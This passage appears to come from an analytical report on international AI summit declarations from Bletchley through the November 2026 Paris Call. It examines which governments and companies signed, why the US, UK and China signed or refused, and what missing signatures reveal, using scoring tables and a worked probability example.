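The signatories of the Paris Call did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Their promise of "strict compliance" refers to standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. The promise adds political weight to demanding standards that companies must already meet, but it gives companies nothing to comply with in countries that have no standards. Each country still decides for itself what is too dangerous, although the Seoul ministers had hoped to decide this together.

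The framework, the repository and the alert system also have no deadline, and no body is in charge of building them. The signatories recognise that the international network of institutes "can play" a role in making results comparable, but they do not ask it to write the framework.

CeSIA, a French centre for research and policy advice on major AI risks, criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement, Stanciuc reported. The centre had made much the same complaint about New Delhi in February, in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). CeSIA has a stake in the argument, since its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), lists a campaign for binding international "red lines" among his main projects. But the criticism accurately describes the text, which sets no penalty for a company that signs and then builds no shutdown mechanism.

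The French presidency and the companies don't seem to have answered CeSIA publicly. They could reasonably reply that governments and rival developers would not have accepted binding limits after one meeting, and that a common evaluation method has to come before common limits. Two governments can't usefully agree to stop at a given level of risk if their testers would measure the same model differently. This defence only works if the signatories build the method, and they set themselves no deadline.

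### Who signed the Paris Call

The list of signatories changed within a day. An early copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. According to this copy, the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Stanciuc gave the same six countries and ten companies in an article published on the evening of 10 November, but the Dutch government had published a list of nine countries and nine companies that morning. The Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. The Dutch page doesn't list the civil society groups or explain the changes.

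The copies also differ in wording. In the Dutch and Élysée copies, the participants call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy, which may reproduce an earlier draft, omits verification. Verification means checking whether others have done what they promised, so its inclusion matters to anyone who wants stronger agreements. But the word appears only in a list of priorities from the discussion, and none of the three commitments includes a procedure for it.

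The missing signatures matter more than these changes. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. Macron nonetheless wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "from all" on the three priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so the Paris Call covers two of the most important American developers but not the government that regulates them.

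Only four of the ten countries that backed the 2023 Bletchley statement on testing are on the Dutch list (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), and the EU, which also backed it, is not. Only four of the ten companies are on the list (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI). The Paris Call goes further into the duties of developers than the Bletchley statement did, but fewer of the major developers accepted them.

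The signatories also changed between texts issued weeks apart. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems on 21 September 2026, and that France did not sign. This appears to be the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that France and the other signatories of the Paris Call cited approvingly in that text seven weeks later.

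### What a smaller agreement needs

The three cases point to four things that help a small group carry out its promises. The group needs the governments and companies that can do what the text describes, a task specific enough for outsiders to tell whether it has been done, a deadline, and a person or body responsible for the work.

The table scores each text from 0 to 2 on each point. The Seoul scores are for the thresholds pledge, and the table also includes the company commitments for comparison.

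| Text | Members | Task | Date | Someone responsible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Seoul thresholds pledge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Paris Call | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Seoul company commitments* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Bletchley gets full marks for its members because the group included most of the leading developers of the time and the governments of the countries where they were based. China's absence mattered less for this task, since the companies present could open their models to tests without China's involvement. The statement loses a point on the task because no company promised access to its models. Britain's institute supplied the date and took responsibility.

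The thresholds pledge had a clear task, but its date was only an "ambition" and no one was responsible for meeting it. It scores 1 for members because a common definition of severe risk needs every country with a major developer, and China had not signed. The Paris Call loses a point for members because the United States, China, Google and Meta are missing. It loses another for its task because, although the public repository is specific, a "common framework" could mean almost anything.

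The scores involve judgement, and anyone who knows what happened after Bletchley and Seoul will be tempted to score those texts to match. Four texts are also too few to prove a rule. Britain's institute might have succeeded because it had money and a prime minister's attention, and the statement's wording might have made little difference.

Adding the scores may also be too generous, because it lets strength on one point make up for weakness on another. The thresholds pledge had the clearest task of the three government texts and still did not lead to thresholds in Paris. If every element is necessary, multiplying the scores makes more sense. Bletchley then gets 8 out of 16, the company commitments get 16, and the thresholds pledge and the Paris Call both get zero.

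Unlike the Seoul ministers, the signatories of the Paris Call can still fill in what is missing. They could ask the network of institutes to draft the common framework, since it already works on comparing evaluations. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a natural deadline. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 the same year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), and could present the network's draft there. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments most obviously missing from the Paris Call's signatories.

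## Deciding whether to sign and explaining a refusal

After the host finalizes a summit text, a government can sign it, sign it and state its own interpretation, sign only side texts, wait, or decline. If it declines, it can give reasons or keep quiet. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have tried most of these options since 2023 and have rarely explained their choices fully.

### What each option gains and costs

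Signing is usually the easiest choice. It pleases the host, puts a government's name beside those of its allies, and lets its diplomats quote the text to other signatories later. The government gives up little in return if the text requires little. But it signs the whole document, including any phrase its leaders have campaigned against, and opponents at home can quote that phrase back to them.

A government can limit this disadvantage by signing and stating how it understands the text. Treaty law has a formal version of this, the interpretative declaration. At the United Nations, delegations often let a resolution pass by consensus and then read out an "explanation of position". AI summits have no set place for such statements, so governments make them elsewhere. Italy recorded its doubts about the Paris public interest platform in an EU vote, and the United States gave its view of global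 governance in a speech in New Delhi. Few people notice these statements. The list of names shows an ordinary signature, so a reader who hasn't followed the speeches may assume that all the signatories meant the same thing.

Side texts suit a government that likes some of a summit's work but not its main declaration. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the Paris declaration mattered far less than the money, open-source tools and data-sharing agreements that came out of the summit. If he is right, a government that joins the projects without signing the declaration loses little of practical value. It still gets bad headlines, because reporters look for its name among the main declaration's signatories.

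A government can easily wait to sign, since both France and India kept their lists open after their summits. Waiting lets it see who else has signed, which EU governments couldn't do when they voted on the Paris text. This is most useful to a government whose decision depends on another's, such as one that wants to sign only if the United States does. If it signed first, the United States might not follow, and if it refused, it could look foolish if the United States signed the next day. But a government that waits gives up most of the publicity, and outsiders will count it among the refusals until it signs.

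A government that declines to sign a declaration avoids endorsing wording it dislikes. If it gives reasons, it tells the host what to change next time and reassures allies that it doesn't object to everything. Critics can also compare those reasons with what the government signs later. A government that gives no reasons can change its mind without contradicting itself, but other people will explain the refusal for it.

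### Three governments and six texts

The table shows what the three governments did with the five main texts of the summit series and with the Paris Call of November 2026.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Not in the group that issued it |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Took part, did not sign |
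| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Took part, did not sign | Took part, did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Took part, did not sign | Signed | Did not sign; unclear whether it took part |

Bletchley and New Delhi were the only summits where all three signed. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) calls New Delhi "a diplomatic victory" for India.

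The table treats each country as a single decision-maker, although two of them changed governments. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Seoul Declaration, whose full title includes the words "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". Nine months later, Trump administration officials reportedly objected to "inclusive" in the Paris Statement. In Britain, a Conservative government signed the first three texts. Labour was in power for the other three, and Andy Burnham had become prime minister by the time of the Paris Call. China's leadership stayed the same, so its different decisions probably had more to do with the texts or the circumstances.

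A missing signature is a refusal only if the government had a chance to sign. The United States and Britain clearly had that chance in Paris, but China's position in Seoul is more complicated.

### China at Seoul and Paris

China was not part of the leaders' meeting that produced the Seoul Declaration. There is no sign that the co-chairs, South Korea and Britain, offered China the declaration to sign, so its missing signature doesn't count as a refusal.

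China did take part in the ministers' meetings the next day, so it could probably have signed the Ministerial Statement, though public accounts don't describe an offer. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China was "not part of the agreements". China published no reason for staying out.

The statement suggests two possible reasons. MLex reported that the ministers pledged to put the themes of the leaders' declaration into practice, so by signing, China would have agreed to help carry out a text it had no part in writing. The ministers also gave several practical tasks to national AI safety institutes, and China had no obvious counterpart. It announced one only around the time of the Paris summit, when CSIS described the new body as China's answer to calls for a safety institute.

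A general dislike of safety commitments is a less convincing explanation, because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier and at least one Chinese company made safety commitments at Seoul. However, the Bletchley Declaration committed governments to much less than the Ministerial Statement did.

China has signed the three declarations in the series that hosts wrote for everyone at the summit. It has not signed any of the texts that came from a smaller group or built on a smaller group's work. Those texts also went into detail about testing models, so nobody can tell from the record whether China objects to how these agreements are made or to their content.

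Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's signature in Paris surprised some observers. But signing had few drawbacks for China and suited its existing policy. One of the statement's priorities was to reduce the digital divide between rich and developing countries, and in July 2024 China had led a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

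China also benefited from the timing. On the day of the signing, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, which he said "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but Hallam thought he appeared to mean China. Because the United States refused to sign, China could present itself as the more cooperative power.

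### The American refusal in Paris

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal. HRD noted after the summit that Washington had yet to issue a statement. The available explanations therefore come from Vance's speech and from press reports of what American officials disliked.

Reporters mostly attributed the refusal to the words "sustainable" and "inclusive". CSIS also listed references to diversity and too much emphasis on multilateralism. These accounts may share a source, since City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* summarised earlier reports, heise online credited Politico, and none of the three named an official.

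In two passages quoted by Computer Weekly, the signatories stress "the diversity of the AI ecosystem" and mention "linguistic diversity". Neither phrase has much to do with the diversity, equity and inclusion programmes that Trump, on his first day in office, ordered federal agencies to end, so "diversity" is an odd word to object to in this text. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, thought the vocabulary itself was the problem, because the administration "blacklists these terms".

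If she was right, France could have renamed the statement and kept much of its meaning, as India later did with its own text. The complaint about multilateralism was harder to satisfy because the signatories wanted closer international cooperation on AI governance, and changing the words would not have hidden that.

Vance spoke earlier on the day the list of names came out. He argued that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", using mainly European examples. He said small companies faced endless costs complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He also said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, made American companies police what governments consider misinformation. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and that American AI had to remain free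 from ideological bias.

Hallam cited Vance's speech to explain why the United States declined to sign. But the passages that he and others quoted are about European law and authoritarian technology. The Paris Statement is not binding, and its signatories promised no new regulation. The speech helps explain why the administration would distrust a European document on AI governance, but in the quoted remarks Vance doesn't identify any sentence in the statement that the administration could not accept.

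Reluctance to sign beside China can't have been decisive for the Americans, because the same administration did so in New Delhi a year later, though his warning about authoritarian regimes might suggest some reluctance.

The United States refused to sign the declaration even though it liked the summit's general direction. According to CSIS, the Trump administration clearly shared Macron's wish to talk less about rights and risks and more about opportunity, light regulation and investment. Macron said in his closing speech that he too wanted to cut red tape, although he thought some regulation was necessary because people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable. This agreement makes the reported objections to particular words more believable.

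### The British refusal in Paris

Britain gave brief reasons for not signing. According to City AM, a government spokesman said that Britain "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration" but that the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or do enough on "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's spokesperson added that Britain would only ever sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

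A government spokesperson also told The Guardian that Britain was still working closely with its partners, and cited the "agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity" it had signed at the summit that day, HRD reported. Because it had signed these agreements, Britain could argue that it objected to one document and not to the whole summit.

The official reasons have some merit. France had deliberately restricted the statement to civil uses of AI, which left out much of national security, and only three of its sentences dealt with safety. People with no interest in defending the British government made similar complaints. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the text failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged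 countries not to sign because it found the declaration extremely vague and unambitious.

A government that finds a declaration too weak can usually sign it and ask for more next time. Refusing makes more sense if the text contains something the government can't accept, and Britain did not publicly identify such a passage.

This is partly why a rival explanation spread quickly. According to reports cited by heise online, Britain did not want to oppose the United States. Tennison said it was unclear whether Britain objected to any part of the statement or was "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

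British officials' remarks encouraged this suspicion. On the Monday, after the American objections became public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force". The next day the prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position". The British government can hardly have missed a disagreement that was already in the press, though the Americans may not have formally notified it.

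Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi casts more doubt on its official reasons for refusing in Paris. The word "governance" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration, so it offered even less practical clarity on global governance than the Paris text. The government could reply that the New Delhi declaration at least had a chapter on security, and that a text can't be unclear about a subject it doesn't try to cover. Still, one obvious difference from Paris was that the United States signed too.

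Some evidence also counts against the rival explanation that Britain was following the United States. Britain signed a side text on sustainability in Paris even though "sustainable" was one of the words that had annoyed the Americans. Canada, Japan and Australia, all close American allies, signed the main declaration, so allies did not have to follow Washington. In November 2026, Britain signed the Paris Call without the United States, although Britain had a different prime minister by then.

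Britain and the United States made the same choice on five of the six texts in the table, but this is weak evidence that Britain follows the United States. Britain hosted or co-chaired the summits that produced three of the five, so the United States could just as well have been following Britain. About 90 countries signed a fourth, the New Delhi Declaration, so it shows little that these two both did. Only the shared refusal at the Paris summit suggests that Britain followed the United States, and the Paris Call is a counterexample to any general pattern.

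Both explanations could easily be true. Britain may have thought the Paris text was too weak to justify irritating a new American administration by signing it. Showing how much each reason mattered would require something like a record of talks between London and Washington, and none is public.

Britain explained its refusal but still faced criticism at home. The fact-checking charity Full Fact told Computer Weekly that the refusal risked undercutting the country's "hard-won credibility as a world leader" on safe and trustworthy AI. Britain had more credibility to lose than most countries because it had started the summit series.

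### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year after refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The two texts address some of the same topics in different language.

| Subject | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" | "AI Impact Summit Declaration" |
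| Safety | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | A chapter on "Secure and Trusted AI"; the word "safety" is absent |
| Environment | Making AI sustainable is a priority | AI should be "resilient and efficient", in MLex's summary |
| Industry | Avoiding market concentration is a priority | Signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Rights | Signatories mention human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | The terms "human rights" and "gender equality" are absent |
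| International rules | Signatories want closer cooperation on AI governance | Signatories will cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty"; the word "governance" is absent |
| New projects | Founding members launch a platform for public-interest AI | Signatories mostly take note of voluntary initiatives |

Some of these changes are mainly about vocabulary. Nolan described the New Delhi text as based on principles of "inclusive, human-centric AI development", although the text doesn't contain the word "inclusive". She also reported that it calls for equitable AI. If the Americans could accept similar ideas in different words, the wording of the Paris text was probably a large part of their problem with it.

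One of two more substantial changes concerned market concentration. In Paris, the signatories made it a priority to avoid such concentration, which would affect American companies most. In New Delhi, Nolan found, the drafters avoided addressing the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few economies and corporations. There is no report that American officials complained about the Paris priority, but the American government had just promised to protect its technology companies from foreign regulators and would have found the later text easier to sign.

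The other deeper change concerns international rules. The Paris signatories called for "a global reflection" on subjects including safety, sustainable development, innovation and respect for international law. The New Delhi signatories promised cooperation that respects national sovereignty, which leaves each government free to set its own rules.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who rejected global governance at the summit, also promoted his own idea of sovereignty. Nolan reported that Kratsios wanted countries to base their AI systems on American technology and develop independent capabilities on top. Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country.

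He rejected global governance in tougher language than Vance, who in Paris had still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster the technology instead of strangling it. American opposition to global governance seems to have hardened between the two summits, so a softer attitude can't explain the signature.

Kratsios's speech also served as an informal interpretation of the New Delhi Declaration. Anyone citing the declaration as American support for international rules would have to ignore what he said at the same summit.

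The United States had other reasons to be on good terms with its host. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing semiconductor supply chains and countering Chinese AI efforts. Nolan took this as a sign that relations were recovering after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. American companies also had large interests in India. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion there the year before, and Anthropic announced a new office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market.

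Both summits offered business opportunities, so those alone don't distinguish them. France used its summit to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS. However, the diplomatic gain from India's entry into Pax Silica had no obvious equivalent in Paris.

The new wording was probably necessary for the United States to sign in New Delhi, and the wish to please India probably made the decision easier. Little in the Indian declaration conflicts with what Vance said in Paris, whereas the French title would have contained "inclusive" and "sustainable" whoever the host was. This judgement rests on only two summits, and both the wording and the host changed between them.

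### Silence on the Paris Call

Neither the United States nor China appears to have published a reason for staying out of the Paris Call.

The American case is more puzzling because Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. He may not have had the authority to sign, since the Government of the Netherlands listed the signatories as heads of state, heads of government and chief executives, and he was none of these. But this would explain only a delay, because a government could still endorse the declaration after the meeting.

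The text may partly explain why the United States did not sign. Its signatories described the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" as an area of consensus, which is hard to reconcile with the American speeches in Paris and New Delhi. But they left safety standards to "competent national authorities", so the United States would not have had to accept a foreign regulator. American industry was not united against the text either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed it.

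It isn't clear that China refused, because Stanciuc did not mention any Chinese participant in the meeting. If France did not invite China, China's absence resembles its absence from the Seoul leaders' text.

Britain's decision was unclear for several hours. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham joined the discussion on 9 November, stressed the importance of international cooperation and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The account does not mention a signature, and Britain was missing from the early list of signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada. But Downing Street issued its account more than two hours before the Élysée posted the declaration, so officials may have written it before the signatures were public. Either Britain signed late on 9 November or the first list was incomplete.

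The United States and China could also still join. A government that has given no reason for staying out can sign later without retracting anything.

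## What a missing signature does and does not show

When a government does not explain why it did not sign, everyone else must rely on the list of signatories. During the negotiations, only the host and a few delegations know who objected to what. Once the host publishes the list, allies, rivals and voters can see which governments did not sign, and each government knows the others have seen it.

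Economists call an action a signal if other people can use it to infer something they can't observe directly, such as what a government wants. Summit hosts hope to send such a signal. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023), then Dutch foreign minister, told a conference on military AI that its "biggest return" was the signal it sent to the world. But a host that publishes its supporters' names also shows who is missing from the list.

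### Why an absence is hard to read

A missing signature can have many explanations, as the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace shows. President Macron launched this declaration on 12 November 2018, and it is separate from the Paris Call on AI of November 2026. Its goals included preventing foreign interference in elections and attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the Arms Control Association's *France Calls for Global Cybersecurity*, 51 countries signed, including every EU member, but the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel did not.

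The US State Department said that it was "not in a position to endorse" the text, although it supported many of the policies in it. It gave no reason when asked, according to VICE News' *The US joined with Russia, China and North Korea*. Some former officials and security experts thought the White House wanted to keep its freedom to carry out cyberattacks, and others thought it distrusted multilateral agreements in general. Paul Triolo, who had spent 25 years on cybersecurity in the US government, suggested that the bureaucracy might just be slow. The White House had lost its cybersecurity coordinator that May.

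A columnist at Federal News Network guessed that American and Israeli diplomats disliked the forum where Macron announced the call. It was a meeting sponsored by UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, which both countries were about to leave.

A government that stayed out to protect its ability to carry out cyberattacks will probably refuse the next text as well, while one held up by a backlog of paperwork may sign within months. Governments missing from the same list need not agree with one another. New America's *Five Things You Need to Know About France’s New Cyber Norm Proposal* judged that the United States, China and Russia probably had different reasons for staying out.

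At the AI summits, a government's decision to sign may also depend on a single word, such as "inclusive" in the Paris Statement, or on its relations with the host. The United States and Britain both refused to sign that statement, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette. The list of signatories doesn't show whether a government that refused thought the text went too far or not far enough.

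A signature is sometimes missing only because the signatory joins later. All the EU's members signed the cyberspace call in 2018, but the EU itself did not join until November 2021, according to Nextgov's *US, EU Join French President’s Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2021). The EU is very unlikely to have opposed a text that all its members supported.

### How much a refusal reveals: a worked example

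A simple calculation shows how much an outsider can learn from a refusal. Suppose that 20 out of 100 governments oppose cooperation on AI and that a host offers all 100 a fairly specific text. 90% of the opponents refuse it. The other 80 governments favour cooperation, but 30% of them refuse because of the wording.

Opponents then account for 18 refusals and supporters of cooperation for 24. If an outsider knows only that a government refused, the chance that it opposes cooperation is 18 in 42, or about 43%. That is more than double the 20% chance before the refusal, but the government is still more likely to favour cooperation than to oppose it.

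Now suppose that the host offers a vague text instead, which 80% of opponents and 95% of the others sign.

| Text | Opponents who sign | Others who sign | Opponents who refuse | Others who refuse | Chance that a signatory is an opponent | Chance that a refuser is an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 2 | 56 | 18 | 24 | 3% | 43% |
| Vague | 16 | 76 | 4 | 4 | 17% | 50% |

A signature lowers the chance that a government is an opponent from 20% to about 3% if the text is specific, but only to about 17% if the text is vague, because most opponents sign the vague text too. A host that collects 92 signatures for a vague text learns very little about most of the governments on its list. It learns more about the eight that refuse, because a government that rejects such an easy text has about a 50% chance of being an opponent.

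All these rates are invented. The calculation assumes that every government had a chance to sign, and that each is either for or against cooperation and doesn't change its mind. It also assumes that the outsider knows how often each type refuses but nothing else about the government in question.

The results are sensitive to both the assumed refusal rates and the starting estimate. If supporters of cooperation refused the specific text only 10% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance of opposition to 69%. If they refused 60% of the time, the chance would rise to only 27%. An outsider who started with a 5% chance that a close ally opposed cooperation would raise that to 14% after a refusal. People who start with different estimates or assume different rates can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same missing signature.

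With the original rates, the chance of opposition rises to 69% after a second refusal of a specific text and 87% after a third, but only if the reasons for each refusal are independent. If a government's lawyers reject the same phrase at three summits, the second and third refusals add little evidence.

### Three summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are separate from the main AI summits but also produce opt-in declarations, so one can look there for repeated refusals on one subject.

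| Summit | Text | Governments attending | Governments endorsing | Share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | More than 50 | Over 60% | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | 64% | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 45 by July 2026 | 53% | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

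The total for The Hague is the least certain. Hoekstra told the closing session that more than 60 countries had endorsed the text. Four months later, he and the defence minister put the figure at more than 50 in a letter to the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023). They did not explain the lower figure, but they confirmed that 80 national delegations came and that the United States and China both joined. Courthouse News reported on the day that twenty attending countries had not signed, which fits Hoekstra's original figure better. If that figure was right, at least 75% of attending countries endorsed the text, and support had already fallen by the Seoul summit.

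The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports 61 supporting states for the Seoul summit and "over 90" countries at its ministers' meeting. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* gives the second figure more exactly, as 96 countries.

The number of endorsements of the declaration from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, kept rising after the summit. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported 35 on the last day, 5 February. Three weeks later there were 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The official list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 names by July.

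Those ten late endorsements give a rough idea of how many missing signatures are only delays. On the last day of the summit, 50 of the 85 attending countries were missing from the list. If all ten late endorsers had attended, a fifth of those 50 endorsed the declaration within about five months.

### What the American and Chinese choices suggest

Of the countries in the table, China comes closest to having refused repeatedly, but it endorsed the text in The Hague. It sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion before deciding not to support the text there, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Waldersee's article for Reuters gives the impression that China had stayed out of both earlier texts, but the Dutch letter and an earlier Reuters report by Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military;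 China opts out*, contradict this.

The texts changed between the summits. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), states mostly "recognise" and "invite", and they acknowledge that adopting AI too slowly could leave a military at a disadvantage, which any government in an arms race could accept. Officials told Lee that South Korea's Blueprint was more "action-oriented". The A Coruña text has 20 principles, which include encouraging clear chains of command and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

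If the Call to Action is treated as a vague text and the other two as specific ones, the rates from the worked example give about a 65% chance that China opposes cooperation, based on its record. But its two refusals were probably not independent. REAIM (2026) presented the A Coruña text as a step towards putting the principles of both earlier documents into practice, and China had already rejected one of those documents. If the second refusal followed automatically from the first, it adds no evidence, and the chance is only about 39%.

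The Biden administration endorsed the first two texts, and the Trump administration declined the third. This contradicts another of the assumptions, that governments don't change their minds. The two administrations disagree about much of foreign policy, so an outsider can't sensibly combine their choices into a single American record.

Delegates in A Coruña gave several reasons for the fall in support. Some told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, a reason that has little to do with military AI. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS added that the summit had taken place later than planned and lost momentum.

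Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem of limiting military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. This makes a refusal to sign harder to interpret, because a government may want limits and still refuse to accept them before its rivals do.

Endorsements seem to be a less reliable measure of support for limits on military AI than RSIS implied by treating them as a "barometer". Support probably did weaken between Seoul and A Coruña, but the host in A Coruña also asked for more, and some of the governments that didn't sign may have objected to the timing or to the other signatories.

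### Two American refusals later reversed

The United States reversed two earlier refusals in 2021, so readers can compare what it said when it stayed out with what it said when it joined.

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Two months later, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to work against terrorist and violent extremist content online. CNN's *Trump administration declines to join Christchurch Call to Action* (2019) reports that the administration said it was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement", although it supported the overall goals. The administration cited unspecified concerns about free speech.

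The Biden administration joined the call on 7 May 2021. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) praised the call's language on freedom of expression and said the United States would take no steps that violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The Trump administration could have signed with the same reservation two years earlier but did not, which suggests that the legal problem was not decisive. RNZ's *US joins Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online* (2021) quotes a simpler explanation from Kevin Covert, the acting head of the US embassy in New Zealand: "We've had an election in the United States." Covert also said that the new administration had made domestic terrorism a high priority.

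A spokesperson for New Zealand's prime minister said that the United States had been a "constructive, engaged partner" since the launch and that its signature formalised the relationship. If that description is even roughly right, anyone who had taken the missing signature as a refusal to cooperate was mistaken, though New Zealand had diplomatic reasons to be polite.

The second reversal came that November, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced in Paris that the United States supported the cyberspace call. Price (2021), in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security*, said for the State Department that this "does not mark a change in U.S. Government policy". He also noted the call's "broadly framed language" and said the United States interpreted it in line with its existing obligations.

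The United States again had a new president, who had promised to work more closely with other countries. Nextgov also pointed to a series of suspected state-backed cyberattacks since he took office. France's position as host may also have helped. That September, the United States had angered France by agreeing to supply submarines to Australia, which cancelled a French contract as a result. Supporting Macron's call was an easy way to improve relations, though nobody has shown that this was the motive.

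If Price was right that policy had not changed, the 2018 refusal was poor evidence of disagreement about policy. But governments like to appear consistent, and the Trump administration had loosened the limits on offensive cyber operations. It is safer to conclude that these texts were worded loosely enough for either administration to sign, and that the Trump administration had less interest in doing so.

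Both refusals lasted until the administration changed. The United States refused to sign the Paris Statement in 2025, but the same administration signed in New Delhi a year later, so the refusal did not predict its next choice.

### Headlines and cover for other refusers

Visible division over a text affects how the public hears about it. CSIS observed that the countries that refused to sign the Paris Statement dominated news coverage of it. Law Gazette began its report by saying that legal controls on AI had "hit an obstacle", although the statement would not have created any legal controls. In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *France has launched a global cyber arms pact* described the cyberspace call as "shunned by countries that really matter". A consensus text might have been duller, but reporters could not have focused on who had not signed it.

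The same headlines can embarrass a government that refuses to sign. VICE News grouped the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and Michael Carpenter, a former White House official, said the refusal "puts us in very bad company". This pressure is, in theory, an advantage of a public list, though the Trump administration left office in January 2021 without signing either the Christchurch Call or the cyberspace call.

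A major power's refusal might also make it easier for others to refuse, because a small country attracts less criticism if the United States has refused too. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) described the American absence from the Christchurch Call as a sign of a "dangerous divide" between the White House and its allies, but those allies did not follow the American example. After the Paris summit in 2025, Faisal Lalani, a researcher quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), thought Britain had probably followed the United States for fear of losing American cooperation with its AI institute. He offered no evidence for this, and was pleasantly surprised that more countries had not refused.

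The military summits offer mixed evidence for the cover theory. As the theory would predict, endorsements fell from 61 in Seoul to 45 in A Coruña, when the United States joined China in staying out. But the 61 countries in Seoul had signed despite China's refusal. Daum named nine of them, and all except the United States also endorsed the A Coruña text. One of those eight was Britain, which had refused the Paris Statement alongside the United States a year earlier. The ten late endorsers signed after the American and Chinese refusals were public.

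Those nine were prominent countries, and most had their own views on military AI, so they may be the least likely to need another country's decision to justify their own. Comparing the full Seoul and A Coruña lists would show which countries dropped out. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the American refusal from that of a more demanding text.

A failed show of unity could also make governments give up on summits. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end. However, CSIS linked this to the lack of tangible results, not the missing signatures, and India hosted the next summit as planned.

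### Finding where agreement ends

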